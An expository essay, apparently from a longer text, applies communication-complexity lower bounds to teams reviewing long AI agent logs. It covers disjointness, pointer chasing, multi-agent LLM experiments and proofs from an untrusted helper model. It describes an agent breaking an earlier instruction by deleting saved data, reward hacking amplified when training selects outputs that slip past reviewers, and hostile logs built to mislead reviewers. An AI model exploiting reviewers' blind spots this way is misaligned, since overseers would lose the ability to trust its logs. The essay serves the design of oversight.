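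Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that any randomised protocol for disjointness that is right at least two-thirds of the time on every input needs a number of bits proportional to n. Razborov published a simpler and more influential proof the same year. Roughgarden considers this lower bound the one result to remember from the field, because so many others follow from it.

Proving such a theorem requires inputs on which every short protocol often fails, and these are hard to find. If each approval independently has an even chance of being in each set, the chance of no overlap is (3/4)ⁿ. That is practically zero for 20,000 approvals, so the readers can answer "overlap" without communicating. If each set instead has about √n elements, here 141, either answer is reasonably likely, but Alice can list her approvals in about 2,100 bits. Razborov's inputs avoid both problems. Each half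 uses exactly a quarter of the approvals. Three times out of four the halves have none in common, and otherwise they have exactly one. The sets are too large to list in a short message, and the verdict depends on a single approval that could be any of the 20,000. Someone who had read both halves could name it in 15 bits, but each reader has read only one half.

In 2002 Bar-Yossef and colleagues gave a proof that resembles the entropy argument for INDEX. If the conversation revealed almost nothing about approval 7 on logs where no approval appears in both halves, it would look nearly the same whether only the first half or only the second half used approval 7. A version of the mixing argument for randomised protocols shows that it would also look nearly the same whether neither half or both halves used approval 7. But the verdict has to change if both did, so the conversation must reveal at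 least some fixed fraction of a bit about approval 7, and likewise about every other approval. When the approvals are independent of one another, these amounts add up to at least a fixed fraction of n bits, so the conversation must be at least that long.

### What an estimate costs

Readers may be content to know roughly how consistent a report is. Suppose the agent inspects all 20,000 machines twice, once in each half of the report, and the readers want to know what share of the verdicts changed. Alice and Bob can use shared coins to pick 400 machines, and Alice sends Bob her verdicts on those, which takes 400 bits. The estimate will be within five percentage points of the truth about 95% of the time. Getting within one point takes about 10,000 bits, and getting within half a point would take a sample larger than the full list.

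No method can do much better than this, as the gap-Hamming problem shows. In that problem, Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and must decide whether the strings differ in fewer or more than half of the positions, by a margin of some small multiple of √n. Either answer counts as correct if the difference falls within that margin. For 20,000 machines, √n is about 141, so the readers must tell roughly 9,900 changed verdicts from 10,100. A one-way note must again grow in proportion to n, and Chakrabarti and Regev later extended the result to conversations of any length. Applying the bound to shorter strings shows that estimating the changed share to within ε takes at least some multiple of 1/ε² bits.

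Roughgarden derives the one-way result from INDEX by a reduction that needs no communication. Alice holds a string x with an odd number of bits, Bob holds a position i, and they share a random string r. Alice writes down 1 if r agrees with x in more than half of the positions and 0 otherwise, and Bob writes down the bit of r at position i. Usually the other positions settle Alice's bit, and then her bit matches Bob's half the time. But if the other positions split evenly, position i decides, and the two bits match if x has a 1 there and differ if it has a 0. For a string of 101 bits, the chance of an even split is about 8%, so overall the bits match 54% of the time if x has a 1 at position i and 46% if it has a 0. Alice and Bob repeat this with fresh random strings to build two long strings, and Bob can tell the bit of x at position i from whether these differ in more or less than half of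 their positions. A short note for gap-Hamming would therefore give a short note for INDEX, which is impossible.

An estimate, like a small sample, doesn't help find a single fault. If one approval among 20,000 is used twice, an estimate from a short note is far too imprecise to reveal it.

### More than two readers

In a chain of 200 readers, the notes grow as the facts accumulate. Each of the first 100 chunks of the inspection report contains 200 results. With a 10% error, reader 1's note must be at least 106 bits long, reader 2's at least 212, and reader 100's at least 10,620. If the last chunk may contain the passage that relies on an early result, the next 99 notes must be as long as reader 100's. The 199 notes then total about 1.6 million bits, mostly because readers keep copying the same facts.

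On a shared board, each result has to appear only once. The first 100 readers can each post a little over 106 bits, or somewhat more than 10,620 in total. For disjointness without randomness, a board needs at least 20,000 bits, an average of 100 from each of 200 readers. Somebody still has to read the whole board. A late reader could skip most of it by searching for machine 14,207, but one-way notes don't allow that, because searching for a chosen fact amounts to asking a question.

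Notes can need to be long even when the answer appears in many places. *Optimal Communication Complexity of Chained Index* (2024) studies a chain of readers. The first holds a list of n bits, the second holds a position in that list and a new list, the third holds a position in the second list, and so on through k lookups. All the lookups have the same answer, and the last reader has to announce it. The notes together must have at least a constant multiple of n − k log n bits. With 199 lookups in lists of 20,000 bits, that expression is about 17,000, so the repetition hardly lowers the bound.

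### Nayebi's bound on agreement

One lower bound for many parties comes from work on AI alignment itself. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some of them human and some AI, who have to agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each agent starts with its own beliefs and its own private information about the situation. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, except with some small probability δ. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every protocol needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

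M N² log(1/ε)

In an earlier version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) describes the hard case, where the objective depends on a sum of numbers that different agents hold privately. Each pair of agents needs about log(1/ε) bits to compute the sum to within ε, and these bits add up over all pairs and all objectives. With five objectives, 200 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression for the total comes to about 1.3 million, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a small set of objectives.

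An organisation can't use the bound on communication among many evaluators to work out how long its reviewers' notes must be, because the bound doesn't include the length of the text. It also requires every pair of agents to agree, while in a piecewise review only the last reader has to reach the right verdict. Agents can even agree completely when none of them knows the answer, as Chu and Shen's two agents did with the connectors.

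Nayebi also proves a larger bound that grows with D, the number of possible states of the world. This bound does not cover notes that report definite facts, although it seems at first closer to the length of a text. It applies only to a way of reaching agreement in which no bit of a message may change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a constant factor, and a reader who writes "the agent has used approval 12" rules out many states completely.

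### Ordinary logs and trained models

The INDEX bound limits Bob's average performance as well as his worst case, because the entropy argument is about random facts. With a 2,000-bit note about 20,000 random results, he will be wrong about at least 31% of them on average. Readers might object that all the bounds in this section are worst-case and that real logs are much easier to summarise. The INDEX bound doesn't depend on rare or contrived inputs, but it does depend on the facts being independent.

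The facts in ordinary logs are often not independent. The first half of the inspection report takes up 24 million bits, but it contains only 20,000 yes-or-no results, and even those may be related. If the machines came in 50 batches and each batch passed or failed as a whole, 50 bits would record every result. If only 100 machines failed, there are about 2⁹⁰⁴ possible sets of failures, so about 904 bits are enough to identify the right one, and a plain list of the failures is 100 numbers long. The n in the bounds is the number of independent facts that a later passage might depend on, and for many long texts it is far smaller than the number of words.

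The structure of real logs is less reassuring for disjointness. Roughgarden reports that Babai and colleagues showed in 1986 that about √n log n bits are enough if the two sets are drawn independently. For 20,000 approvals, that is around 2,000 bits. But the two halves of a log aren't independent, because the same agent writes both. An agent that keeps track of its approvals will avoid reusing them, so its two sets will be large and share perhaps one approval. Such sets are very nearly the inputs that Razborov chose because they are hard.

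If the readers' verdicts feed back into training, there is also no fixed population of outputs on which to measure the readers' accuracy, because training favours whatever passes their check. Suppose 1% of a model's logs break an early instruction in a way the readers miss, and these logs score higher than any that obey it because breaking the instruction makes the task easier. If the developers train on the best of 16 attempts at each task, the selected log will break the instruction 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of the time. If the retrained model then breaks the instruction in 15% of its logs, the next round of selection raises the figure to about 93%, even if the model has no intention to deceive anyone.

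Nayebi reaches a related conclusion by considering agents with limited computing power that learn about a large space of situations by sampling. These agents see too few of the rare situations in which losses are high. Nayebi argues that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is therefore inevitable somewhere in the space, and that oversight should concentrate on the parts most critical to safety. This is a reason to expect blind spots in any check that is practical to run, but not to expect that a particular model will find them. Training cannot reinforce a fault that never appears in the model's attempts. How close selection brings a model to the theoretical worst case is an empirical question, and probably depends on how much there is to gain from the fault.

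Readers can still use structure if they check for it instead of assuming it. Suppose agents normally use their approvals in numerical order. Each reader then passes on only the highest number used so far, which takes 15 bits, and rejects the log if any approval in their own chunk is out of order. Every log that uses an approval twice breaks the order somewhere, so careful readers catch all of them, including any that training has favoured. But they also reject honest logs that use the approvals in a different order.

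## What changes when readers can ask again or reread

Alice's note about the 20,000 machines shrinks to a single bit if Bob first sends her the 15-bit number of the machine he needs. *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (Jain and Nayak, 2010) describes a compromise in which Bob sends the first few bits of the position he needs, and Alice replies with every fact that the position could still refer to. Each extra bit from Bob halves her reply.

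| Bits from Bob | Bits from Alice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 625 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 1 |

No protocol can do much better, even if Bob already knows every result before the one he needs. If he reveals only b bits about his position, Alice must reveal at least n/2^(cb) bits about her string, where c is a constant. Jain and Nayak credit this result to Chakrabarti and Kondapally. Set disjointness, by contrast, requires a lot of communication no matter how many messages the readers exchange.

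A short question can also take a long time to answer. An early reader who has forgotten the details must reread their chunk, which takes 21 minutes. A text search will find the right line for a question about machine 14,207. But when the reader of chunk 160 asks whether the user ever said anything about saved data, the answer could be in any of the 159 earlier chunks, in wording that a search might miss. Rereading them all takes about 56 hours. Asking the earlier readers many questions at once saves time because each person rereads only once, but this works only if no question depends on the answer to another.

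### Following a chain of references

Suppose a payment in the first half of the log cites an approval in the second half, the approval cites a request in the first half, the request cites a policy in the second half, and so on. Nobody can ask about the policy before finding the request. Theorists call this problem pointer chasing. In it, Alice and Bob each hold a list of n references to entries in the other's list. They start at Alice's first entry, follow k references in turn, and must find the last bit of the kth reference.

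Let n be 20,000 and k be 10. Alice sends the first reference, Bob looks it up and sends the second, and they continue in turn until they have the answer after ten messages. Each message is at most 15 bits, so the total is at most 150 bits. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives a simple way to find the answer in nine messages. Bob adds to his first message the last bit of every reference in his list. When Alice finds the ninth reference, she already knows the last bit of the tenth and announces it. But Bob's addition is 20,000 bits long, which makes the conversation more than 100 times longer than the one with ten messages.

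Nisan and Wigderson (1993), in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited*, showed that having one round too few can exponentially increase the number of bits readers must exchange. Without randomness, readers who are one message short need a number of bits that grows at least as fast as n − k log n. The same is true if they have all k messages but Bob must send the first, because he doesn't yet know where the chain enters his list. Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, gives a short proof that the deterministic case requires at least n/8 bits, which is 2,500 here.

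The bounds for randomised protocols took longer to settle. In *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) also studied what happens when readers may send as many messages as they like, which apparently nobody had done before. The table gives the main lower bounds for lists of 20,000 references, without constant factors.

| Result | Expression | k = 10 | k = 100 |
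|---|---|---|---|
| Nisan and Wigderson, one message short, no randomness | n − k log n | 19,857 | 18,571 |
| Nisan and Wigderson, one message short, with randomness | n/k² − k log n | 57 | none |
| Yehudayoff (2020), one message short, with randomness | n/k − k log n | 1,857 | none |
| Mao and colleagues, one message short, with randomness | n/k + k | 2,010 | 300 |
| Fischer and colleagues, any number of messages | k log(n/k) | 110 | 764 |

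"None" means the expression is negative and so gives no bound. The last row shows that sending one reference per message uses close to the fewest bits of any method, even for readers with unlimited time to talk. It uses 1,500 bits for a chain of 100.

Stopping one message short matters less when the chain is very long. In Nisan and Wigderson's randomised protocol, Alice and Bob use shared random coin flips to pick some positions and exchange the references at those positions in advance. If the chain later reaches one of them, whoever is about to write can take the other's next step as well as their own, which saves two messages. For a chain of 1,000 references, sharing 200 from each list is enough. This adds 6,000 bits to the 15,000 already needed to follow the chain, and a chain that never visits an entry twice has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of missing every shared position. For a chain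 of ten, the same method would have the readers exchange their entire lists.

Chains of evidence in a log probably have only a few steps, so the number of rounds matters a lot. If a team plans for three messages but verifying a payment requires following a chain of five references, the readers will have to either write very long notes or leave the payment unverified.

### Reading backwards

Readers can sometimes avoid asking questions by reading the chunks in a different order. If every reference points to something earlier in the log, readers who start with the last chunk and work towards the first can follow a whole chain in one pass. Their note holds only the reference they are currently looking for. They still read the text within each chunk in its normal order.

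Nested structures are the best-studied case. Suppose an agent writes a data file with one million tags, each of which opens or closes a section of type A or type B. The file is well formed if every closing tag matches the most recent section still open, as with nested brackets. With only one type, readers could count how many sections were open, which takes 20 bits. With two types, the obvious method is to remember the type of every open section, which can take 500,000 bits. Without randomness, any one-pass method needs notes that grow in proportion to the file.

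In *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (2009), Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak found a randomised one-pass method that needs about √n log n bits, which they later reduced to √(n log n). In the original version, readers cut the file into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 tags. In each block, they match and cross out the sections that both open and close there, which leaves closing tags followed by opening tags. They then add a fingerprint of the remaining opening tags to the note. To compute it, they choose a large prime p and a secret random number α, and add αʰ for each type A tag that opens a section at depth h. Type B tags add nothing. As the sections close, readers subtract αʰ for each closing tag of type A. Once all the sections covered by a fingerprint have closed, the total must be divisible by p.

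If p is at least n², a badly formed file passes with probability at most one in a million. Each fingerprint takes 51 bits, including a count of the sections still open. The note may hold 1,000 fingerprints, or 51,000 bits, which is about twice the length of a 500-word note.

Magniez and colleagues also found that a second pass in the reverse direction reduces the requirement to about (log n)² bits. Their two-pass method keeps merging fingerprints, so the note never holds more than 40 of them, or about 3,200 bits. Merging loses information, so if one section opens as A and closes as B, and another at the same depth opens as B and closes as A, the two mistakes cancel out in a merged fingerprint. But Magniez and colleagues proved that the backward pass checks any mismatched pair that the forward pass leaves unchecked.

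Rereading the file forwards helps much less. Jain and Nayak proved that T passes in the same direction need notes of at least a constant multiple of √n/T bits, and *Information Cost Tradeoffs for Augmented Index and Streaming Language Recognition* (2010) contains an independent proof of a similar bound. If the file were 100 times longer, the notes for the forward method would be more than ten times longer, while those for the two-way method would less than double.

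The files that are hard to check in one forward pass contain many copies of the INDEX problem. In each copy, a long string of tags comes shortly before a check on one position in that string. Someone reading forwards sees the string before knowing which position will be checked, while someone reading backwards learns the position first and only has to remember that.

The same idea applies to the agent that deleted saved data in chunk 160. Readers going forwards have to pass on every instruction that might matter later, but readers going backwards can pass on a list of deletions, and the reader of chunk 12 can check the instruction there against that list. If the agent deleted files 30 times but received thousands of instructions, the backward note is much shorter. That note also needs to record any instruction that withdraws an earlier one. A backward pass takes the same 70 hours as a forward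 pass, so the team can choose the direction with the shorter list.

Reading in both directions doesn't always help. *Streaming algorithms for recognizing nearly well-parenthesized expressions* (2012) cites a proof that, for some other rules about nested structure, a reader who makes T passes over a text of length n needs notes that grow in proportion to n/T, whatever the direction of the passes.

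### Three kinds of task for teams of AI agents

Communication complexity doesn't count the work each party does alone. In an analysis presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues counted that work too, because they wanted to know what teams of language models gain from dividing a text.

In their model, w agents each hold a separate chunk of an input of N tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, an agent can add a token to its own reasoning, send one to another agent or to all of them, or receive one. A manager agent gives the final answer. A scheme's communication is the number of times agents send a token, and its depth is the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another, which roughly corresponds to waiting time. The agents are idealised transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They have the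 same number of layers however long the input is, and each attention head looks up one position in the text at a time.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that a team of agents can't get faster without sending more messages. If a fixed number of messages is enough for a task however many agents share it, then a single agent can do the task in a fixed number of steps. This leaves three possibilities, and the researchers found a natural task for each.

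| Task | Depth | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | constant | constant |
| State tracking | N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop reasoning | k | k |

These are rates of growth, and the communication in every row is the least possible. The depth for k-hop reasoning might be reducible by a logarithmic factor, and the log w term in state tracking may be unnecessary.

In recall, the input is a list of keys with their values, and the team has to find the value for one key. Every agent knows the key before it starts, so each searches its own chunk and the one that finds the key reports the value. This is INDEX with the question asked first. Dividing the text lets the team handle a longer list but doesn't make the lookup faster, because a transformer can already look up a key in a few steps.

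State tracking covers the finite-state rules for which readers can combine tables in pairs. With one million tokens and 200 agents, the expression for depth comes to about 5,008, with 5,000 for reading the chunks and 8 for combining the results. A single agent would need about one million steps.

In k-hop reasoning, the team answers a question such as "Who is the supervisor of the boss of John?" from facts scattered across the chunks. The manager first asks all the agents who John's boss is and, when one replies "Mary", asks for Mary's supervisor. Adding agents doesn't speed this up, because the relevant facts may alternate between two agents, as in pointer chasing. Doubling the number of reviewers can therefore halve the time an organisation takes to check a lock rule, but it won't shorten the time needed to follow a chain of references.

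Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these predictions mainly with two of Meta's models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fixed in advance what each agent would send and to which others, ran every experiment 100 times, and compared the teams with a majority vote among usually eight agents that each read the whole input.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested recall on lists of 16 to 2,048 key-value pairs. The teams and the majority vote did about equally well on lists of 64 to 512 pairs, though the vote was sometimes ahead. The teams did better on longer lists. They suggest that on short lists, agents whose chunk lacked the key sometimes made up a value.

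The advantage of teams was clearer in state tracking. The agents had to say whether strings of 16 to 512 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Combining results in a tree, four at a time, was the most accurate method, and its lead grew with the length of the string. Passing all the chunk results straight to one manager was less accurate, but it held up better than majority voting as the strings got longer. The smaller model was less accurate because it more often failed to follow its instructions or miscopied bits. The tree was also the best method for tracking five balls through 4 to 12 swaps, and accuracy fell with more swaps.

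Using more agents reduced the waiting time for the odd-or-even task roughly as the theory predicts, up to a point. With very many small messages, it rose slightly because the models kept repeating the question and explaining their procedure.

The k-hop questions had 4 to 20 steps and drew on 100, 200 or 500 facts, split into chunks of 20 per agent. Agents were told that the fact they needed was probably not in their chunk, and to answer "Not Found" in that case. Asking one step at a time generally beat the majority vote, and its lead grew with the length of the question. At four steps the majority vote sometimes did better, probably because every round is another chance to fail. If a team gets each step right 98% of the time, it answers 92% of four-step questions correctly but only 67% of twenty-step questions. A review that depends on a long exchange therefore needs to check the individual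 answers as well.

### When chunks beat a single reading

Dividing a text makes it harder to connect distant passages, but it also spares a model from having to read everything at once. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to weigh these effects. In their setup, worker models read separate chunks and send notes to a manager model, which answers. They measure how much of the ideal score survives, and write that fraction as a product:

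overall = task × aggregator × model

The task factor is the best score any manager could get from perfect notes in the required format, divided by the ideal score. The aggregator factor is the actual manager's score on perfect notes divided by that best score. The model factor is the actual manager's score on the workers' real notes divided by its score on perfect ones. The system's share of the ideal score is the product of the three, so with factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 it gets 68%. Xu and colleagues call the corresponding losses task noise, aggregator noise and model noise.

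The lower bounds on note length apply to the task factor. If the format allows too few bits for the facts that matter, better workers and a better manager can't recover them. A poor choice of what to report causes a similar loss. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a long list. If one chunk contains 1 and 9, another contains 2 and 7, and each worker reports its own second smallest number, the manager receives 9 and 7 but not the right answer, 2. Xu and colleagues used a planner model to rewrite the instructions so that each worker reported its two smallest numbers.

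Measuring the factors separately would require perfect notes, which aren't available, so the researchers varied the chunk size and inferred which kind of noise dominated. The table gives scores for inputs of 128,000 tokens, with the best chunk size for each model.

| Task | Llama-3.1-70B, whole text | Llama-3.1-70B, chunks | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
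| Finding the Kth largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Summarising a text | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Naming a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

On the number task, Llama and GPT-4o mini working in chunks both beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 when it read the whole text. The comparison slightly favors chunks because it uses the best score from several chunk sizes but only one score for the whole text. That can't explain a rise from 0.09 to 0.57, though, because Llama scored at least 0.39 with every chunk size tested.

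Chunks helped most on tasks that need only short notes. To find the fifth smallest number in a list, for example, each worker has to report only five numbers. Chunks didn't help with working out who is speaking in a script, where a model may need to connect remarks from many scenes. Llama's accuracy on that task fell from 0.17 with chunks of 64,000 tokens to 0.04 with chunks of 1,000. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens didn't help either. With 16,000-token chunks, Llama still named only 7% of the masked characters, and its score for answering questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

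Xu and colleagues also proved that a chunked system must outscore a single model once the text is long enough, if the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the text's length and the chunked system's loss grows at most in proportion. They define loss as minus the logarithm of the fraction of the ideal score that a system achieves. Even if both assumptions hold, the chunked system may do badly. If its loss is proportional to length, its score shrinks exponentially, so both systems could end up close to zero.

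### Newer models and hostile texts

All these measurements come from models released in 2024, now several generations old. The length at which a single reading starts to fail differs between models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o looked up every value correctly at 128,000 tokens, while Llama got 15% right. The lengths at which reading in chunks did better than a single reading are therefore out of date. Counting ones in a string of 512 bits is no longer a useful test either, since current agents can write a program to do it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues left out the reasoning models available in 2025, partly because those models tend to use their own strategy instead of the assigned one. The lower bounds on communication, however, do not depend on the model.

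Work from 2026 suggests that readers don't always need to ask questions. In Chu and Shen's experiments, a single compact message could do as well as a question and a reply. This fits the theory if the sender can tell in advance what the receiver will need, because a question is useful mainly when the sender can't. A complete message can still be hard for a model to use, as Chu and Shen's encoded table was. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in teams where one agent sees the wider context and another has to act. Two messages can both contain the information needed to choose the right action, yet differ in how well the receiving agent can use them. The paper recommends judging a message by the receiver's next decision.

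Newer benchmarks measure communication directly. *Silo-Bench* (2026) sorts its tasks into three levels of communication complexity, so researchers can tell whether a team fails because of the coordination a task requires. *MASBench* (2026) gives two agents different parts of a text, lets them talk for up to ten rounds, and scores their accuracy and message length. These tests could show how close current models come to the theoretical limits.

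Rizvi-Martel and colleagues and Xu and colleagues didn't test texts written to mislead the readers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues assume that the input contains at most one answer to each question, so only one agent should reply. A hostile writer could put two conflicting records of the same approval in different chunks, and the manager would have to decide which to believe. The writer could also build a chain of references longer than the number of rounds the readers had planned for. The readers could respond by rejecting any log with a chain over a fixed length, but they would also reject some honest logs.

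The experimenters also knew what to ask. They gave every worker a precise question and had worked out beforehand how to combine the answers. But the reader who finds the deletion in chunk 160 has no particular reason to ask about instructions in chunk 12. A team can require some questions, such as one about earlier instructions after every deletion, but this covers only the kinds of conflict somebody anticipated.

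## One untrusted helper who supplies a proof

The reader who finds the deletion in chunk 160 would check it against the instruction in chunk 12 if somebody pointed the instruction out. An AI model that has the whole log could point it out, but the readers may have no reason to trust the model, especially if it wrote the log. They therefore need a way to check its claims that takes less work than finding the answer without its help.

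Theorists call this arrangement Merlin-Arthur communication, after the all-knowing wizard and the king who must check what he says. Babai, Frankl and Simon defined it in 1986, but few people worked on it for the next twenty years. Klauck (2011), in *On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity*, suggests that researchers thought it too esoteric. Alice and Bob each hold half of the text, as before. A helper who sees both halves sends them a proof of h bits. Alice and Bob then toss coins, exchange v bits, and accept or reject. The total communication, including the proof, is h + v bits.

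Suppose the helper wants to show that a log is acceptable. Completeness means that if the log is acceptable, some proof leads the readers to accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that if the log is not acceptable, no proof leads them to accept with probability above 1/3. The readers can make both error probabilities much smaller by rechecking the same proof with new random choices, without needing a longer proof. Soundness has to hold against a helper with unlimited computing power, and therefore against any future model.

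Completeness guarantees only that a good log has a convincing proof. If the helper can't find that proof or chooses not to send it, the readers will reject the log.

The proof's length has to count towards the total communication. As Klauck points out, the helper could otherwise give Alice a copy of Bob's entire half. She and Bob could check the copy with a short fingerprint, and every problem would look easy.

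Some claims need only a very short proof. If the user issued one million numbered approvals and the agent used one of them in both halves of the log, the helper can name it in 20 bits, and Alice and Bob can each check for it in their own half. It is much harder to prove that the agent never used the same approval in both halves, because naming a single approval can't prove that.

### A proof about one million approvals

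Without a helper, Alice and Bob need a number of bits proportional to n, the number of approvals, to rule out an overlap, even with randomness. In 2003 Klauck proved that with a helper they still need at least about √n bits. Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* (2008) gives a protocol that needs only about √n log n bits, so Klauck's lower bound can't be raised to n.

To use it, Alice and Bob arrange the million approvals in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. On her copy of the grid, Alice writes a 1 in each cell whose approval appears in her half of the log and a 0 in every other cell. Bob does the same on his copy for his half. Each column has exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 whose value at each row number, from 1 to 1,000, equals the column's entry in that row. Alice's polynomials are a₁ to a₁₀₀₀, and Bob's are b₁ to b₁₀₀₀. All the arithmetic is modulo the prime 2³¹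 − 1, so every number fits in 31 bits.

The helper works out the polynomial

s(X) = a₁(X)b₁(X) + a₂(X)b₂(X) + … + a₁₀₀₀(X)b₁₀₀₀(X)

At each row number, each product is 1 if both halves use that approval and 0 otherwise, so s equals the number of overlaps in that row. The halves share no approval exactly when s is zero at all 1,000 row numbers. Since s has degree at most 1,998, the helper can send it as 1,999 coefficients, or about 62,000 bits.

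Alice can easily confirm that the polynomial she receives is zero at the row numbers, but she also has to check that it is really s. Bob picks a random number r from the roughly two billion available and sends Alice r and the values of his 1,000 polynomials at r, which takes about 31,000 bits. Alice computes her own 1,000 values at r, multiplies each by Bob's corresponding value, adds up the products, and compares the total with the value of the helper's polynomial at r.

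If the helper's polynomial is false, the difference between it and s is a polynomial of degree at most 1,998 that is not zero everywhere. Such a polynomial has at most 1,998 roots, so the false polynomial matches s at no more than 1,998 of the two billion possible values of r. The chance that it passes is at most 1,998/(2³¹ − 1), just under one in a million.

Suppose four approvals are arranged in a grid, with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. Alice's half uses approvals 1 and 4, and Bob's uses only 4.

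| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 − X | X − 1 |
| Bob | 0 | X − 1 |

Here s(X) = (X − 1)², which is 0 in row 1 and 1 in row 2, where the overlap is. A helper who wants to hide the overlap must send a polynomial of degree at most 2 that is zero at both 1 and 2, so it has the form c(X − 1)(X − 2). This equals s(X) at X = 1 and at most one other value. If Bob picks r = 5, the true value is 16 and the false one is 12c. The helper could choose c to make these match only if it knew in advance that r would be 5.

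Bob must therefore keep r secret until the helper has sent the proof. The agent must also have finished the log by then, as with any randomised check.

Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2012), in *Annotations in Data Streams*, adapted the method to a single reader with a small memory who reads a long text once. They call the helper's proof an annotation. This version also works for a chain of 200 reviewers, who choose r at the start and pass along one running value for each column. When a reviewer finds a payment that uses the approval in row x of a column, they update that column's value by adding a number that depends only on x and r. At the end, the running values equal the column polynomials at r, and no reviewer has had to hold the whole grid.

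Instead of comparing two halves, a chain can count how often the agent used each approval. If f is the number of uses of an approval, f(f − 1) is zero when f is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, so the helper has to prove that these terms add up to zero in every row. The sums can be larger than before, so the readers need a prime just above 2⁴⁰. The proof is then about 82,000 bits long and the notes about 41,000. This check finds any approval that the agent used more than once, even if all the uses are in the same chunk. The readers also count the payments, because if there are more than one million, the agent must have used some approval more than once.

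Reviewers need longer messages if they report separately to a third person and cannot share a random r. *Equality, Revisited* (2015) adapts the protocol to this arrangement and uses a total of about n^(2/3) log n bits.

### Longer proofs allow shorter notes

The grid doesn't have to be square. With fewer rows, the helper's polynomial has a lower degree, but Bob has more columns to report. The table gives the lengths for Alice and Bob's original protocol.

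| Rows | Columns | Proof, in bits | Note, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 6,169 | 310,031 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 61,969 | 31,031 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 619,969 | 3,131 |

A similar trade-off holds for every problem in which Alice sends Bob one note and the helper then sends Bob a proof. Chakrabarti and colleagues show that h × v must be at least a constant multiple of the problem's one-way communication complexity without a helper.

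Their argument replaces the helper with a search. Alice sends a number of notes proportional to h, each written with fresh random coins, and Bob goes by the majority, so any given proof has at most a 2⁻ʰ/3 chance of misleading him. Bob then tries all 2ʰ possible proofs himself and accepts if any of them convinces him. The chance that a false proof gets through is at most 1/3. Alice and Bob have then solved the problem without a helper, and Alice has sent a number of bits proportional to hv, so hv can't be much smaller than the one-way complexity.

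INDEX comes close to this limit. Suppose Bob needs the result for machine 14,207 out of 20,000. Alice cuts her list into 100 blocks of 200 results and sends Bob a fingerprint of each block. The helper sends Bob the block that contains machine 14,207, and he checks it against that block's fingerprint. Keeping the error below one in a million takes 28 bits for each fingerprint and 28 for the random number used to compute them, so Alice's note is 2,828 bits long and the proof is 200 bits. Without a helper, even a 10% error required a note of 10,620 bits.

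For disjointness, the product hv must be at least a constant multiple of n, even if Alice and Bob can talk back and forth and the helper sends the proof before they start. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived this by extending Klauck's method. Gavinsky's *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (2026) uses the same method in a one-page proof about a different problem.

The first step is to repeat the check until its error is much smaller than 2⁻ʰ. There are only about 2ʰ possible proofs, so at least one must convince the readers for about a 2⁻ʰ share of the good logs. If the readers agree on that proof beforehand, they no longer need the helper, and their protocol accepts a small share of the good logs and a far smaller share of the bad ones. But on the hard inputs for disjointness, any sizeable group of logs that leads to the same conversation contains a fixed proportion of bad ones. The protocol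 can avoid accepting them only if each conversation results from a tiny group of logs, which requires long conversations.

Not every property becomes this much easier to check. Aaronson and Wigderson show, by counting the possible protocols, that there are functions for which a helper can't reduce the total number of bits much below n. As of 2024, nobody had found a specific function that provably needs much more than √n bits. *New Lower Bounds in Merlin-Arthur Communication and Graph Streaming Verification* (Ghosh and Shah, 2024) describes finding one as a longstanding open problem. A helper also can't always make up for a ban on replies. Klauck gives a problem where one-way notes with a helper are exponentially longer than a two-way conversation without one.

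### Proofs that come before the text

A proof can be far more useful if the readers have it before they start. Suppose the log contains one million response times and the helper claims that the median is 212 milliseconds. Readers who know this claim can count the response times below 212 and those above it, then check that neither count exceeds half a million. Each count takes 20 bits.

If the helper announces the median only after the readers have finished, they won't have counted the right things. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that hv must then be at least a constant multiple of the number of values. They do this by turning an INDEX problem into a median problem. Alice turns the jth bit of her string into the number 2j if the bit is 0 and 2j − 1 if it is 1. Bob adds very small and very large numbers so that the number for his position i becomes the median, which is odd exactly when the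 bit he wants is 1.

In the survey *Stream Verification*, Thaler (2015) calls a protocol prescient if the helper's messages can depend on text the reader hasn't reached yet, and online if they can't. The distinction matters for live monitoring, where nobody knows what the agent will do next. When people review a finished log, the helper has already seen all of it, so the reviewers can ask for its claims before they start reading. An agent's closing report is easier to check if every reader gets it before reading their chunk.

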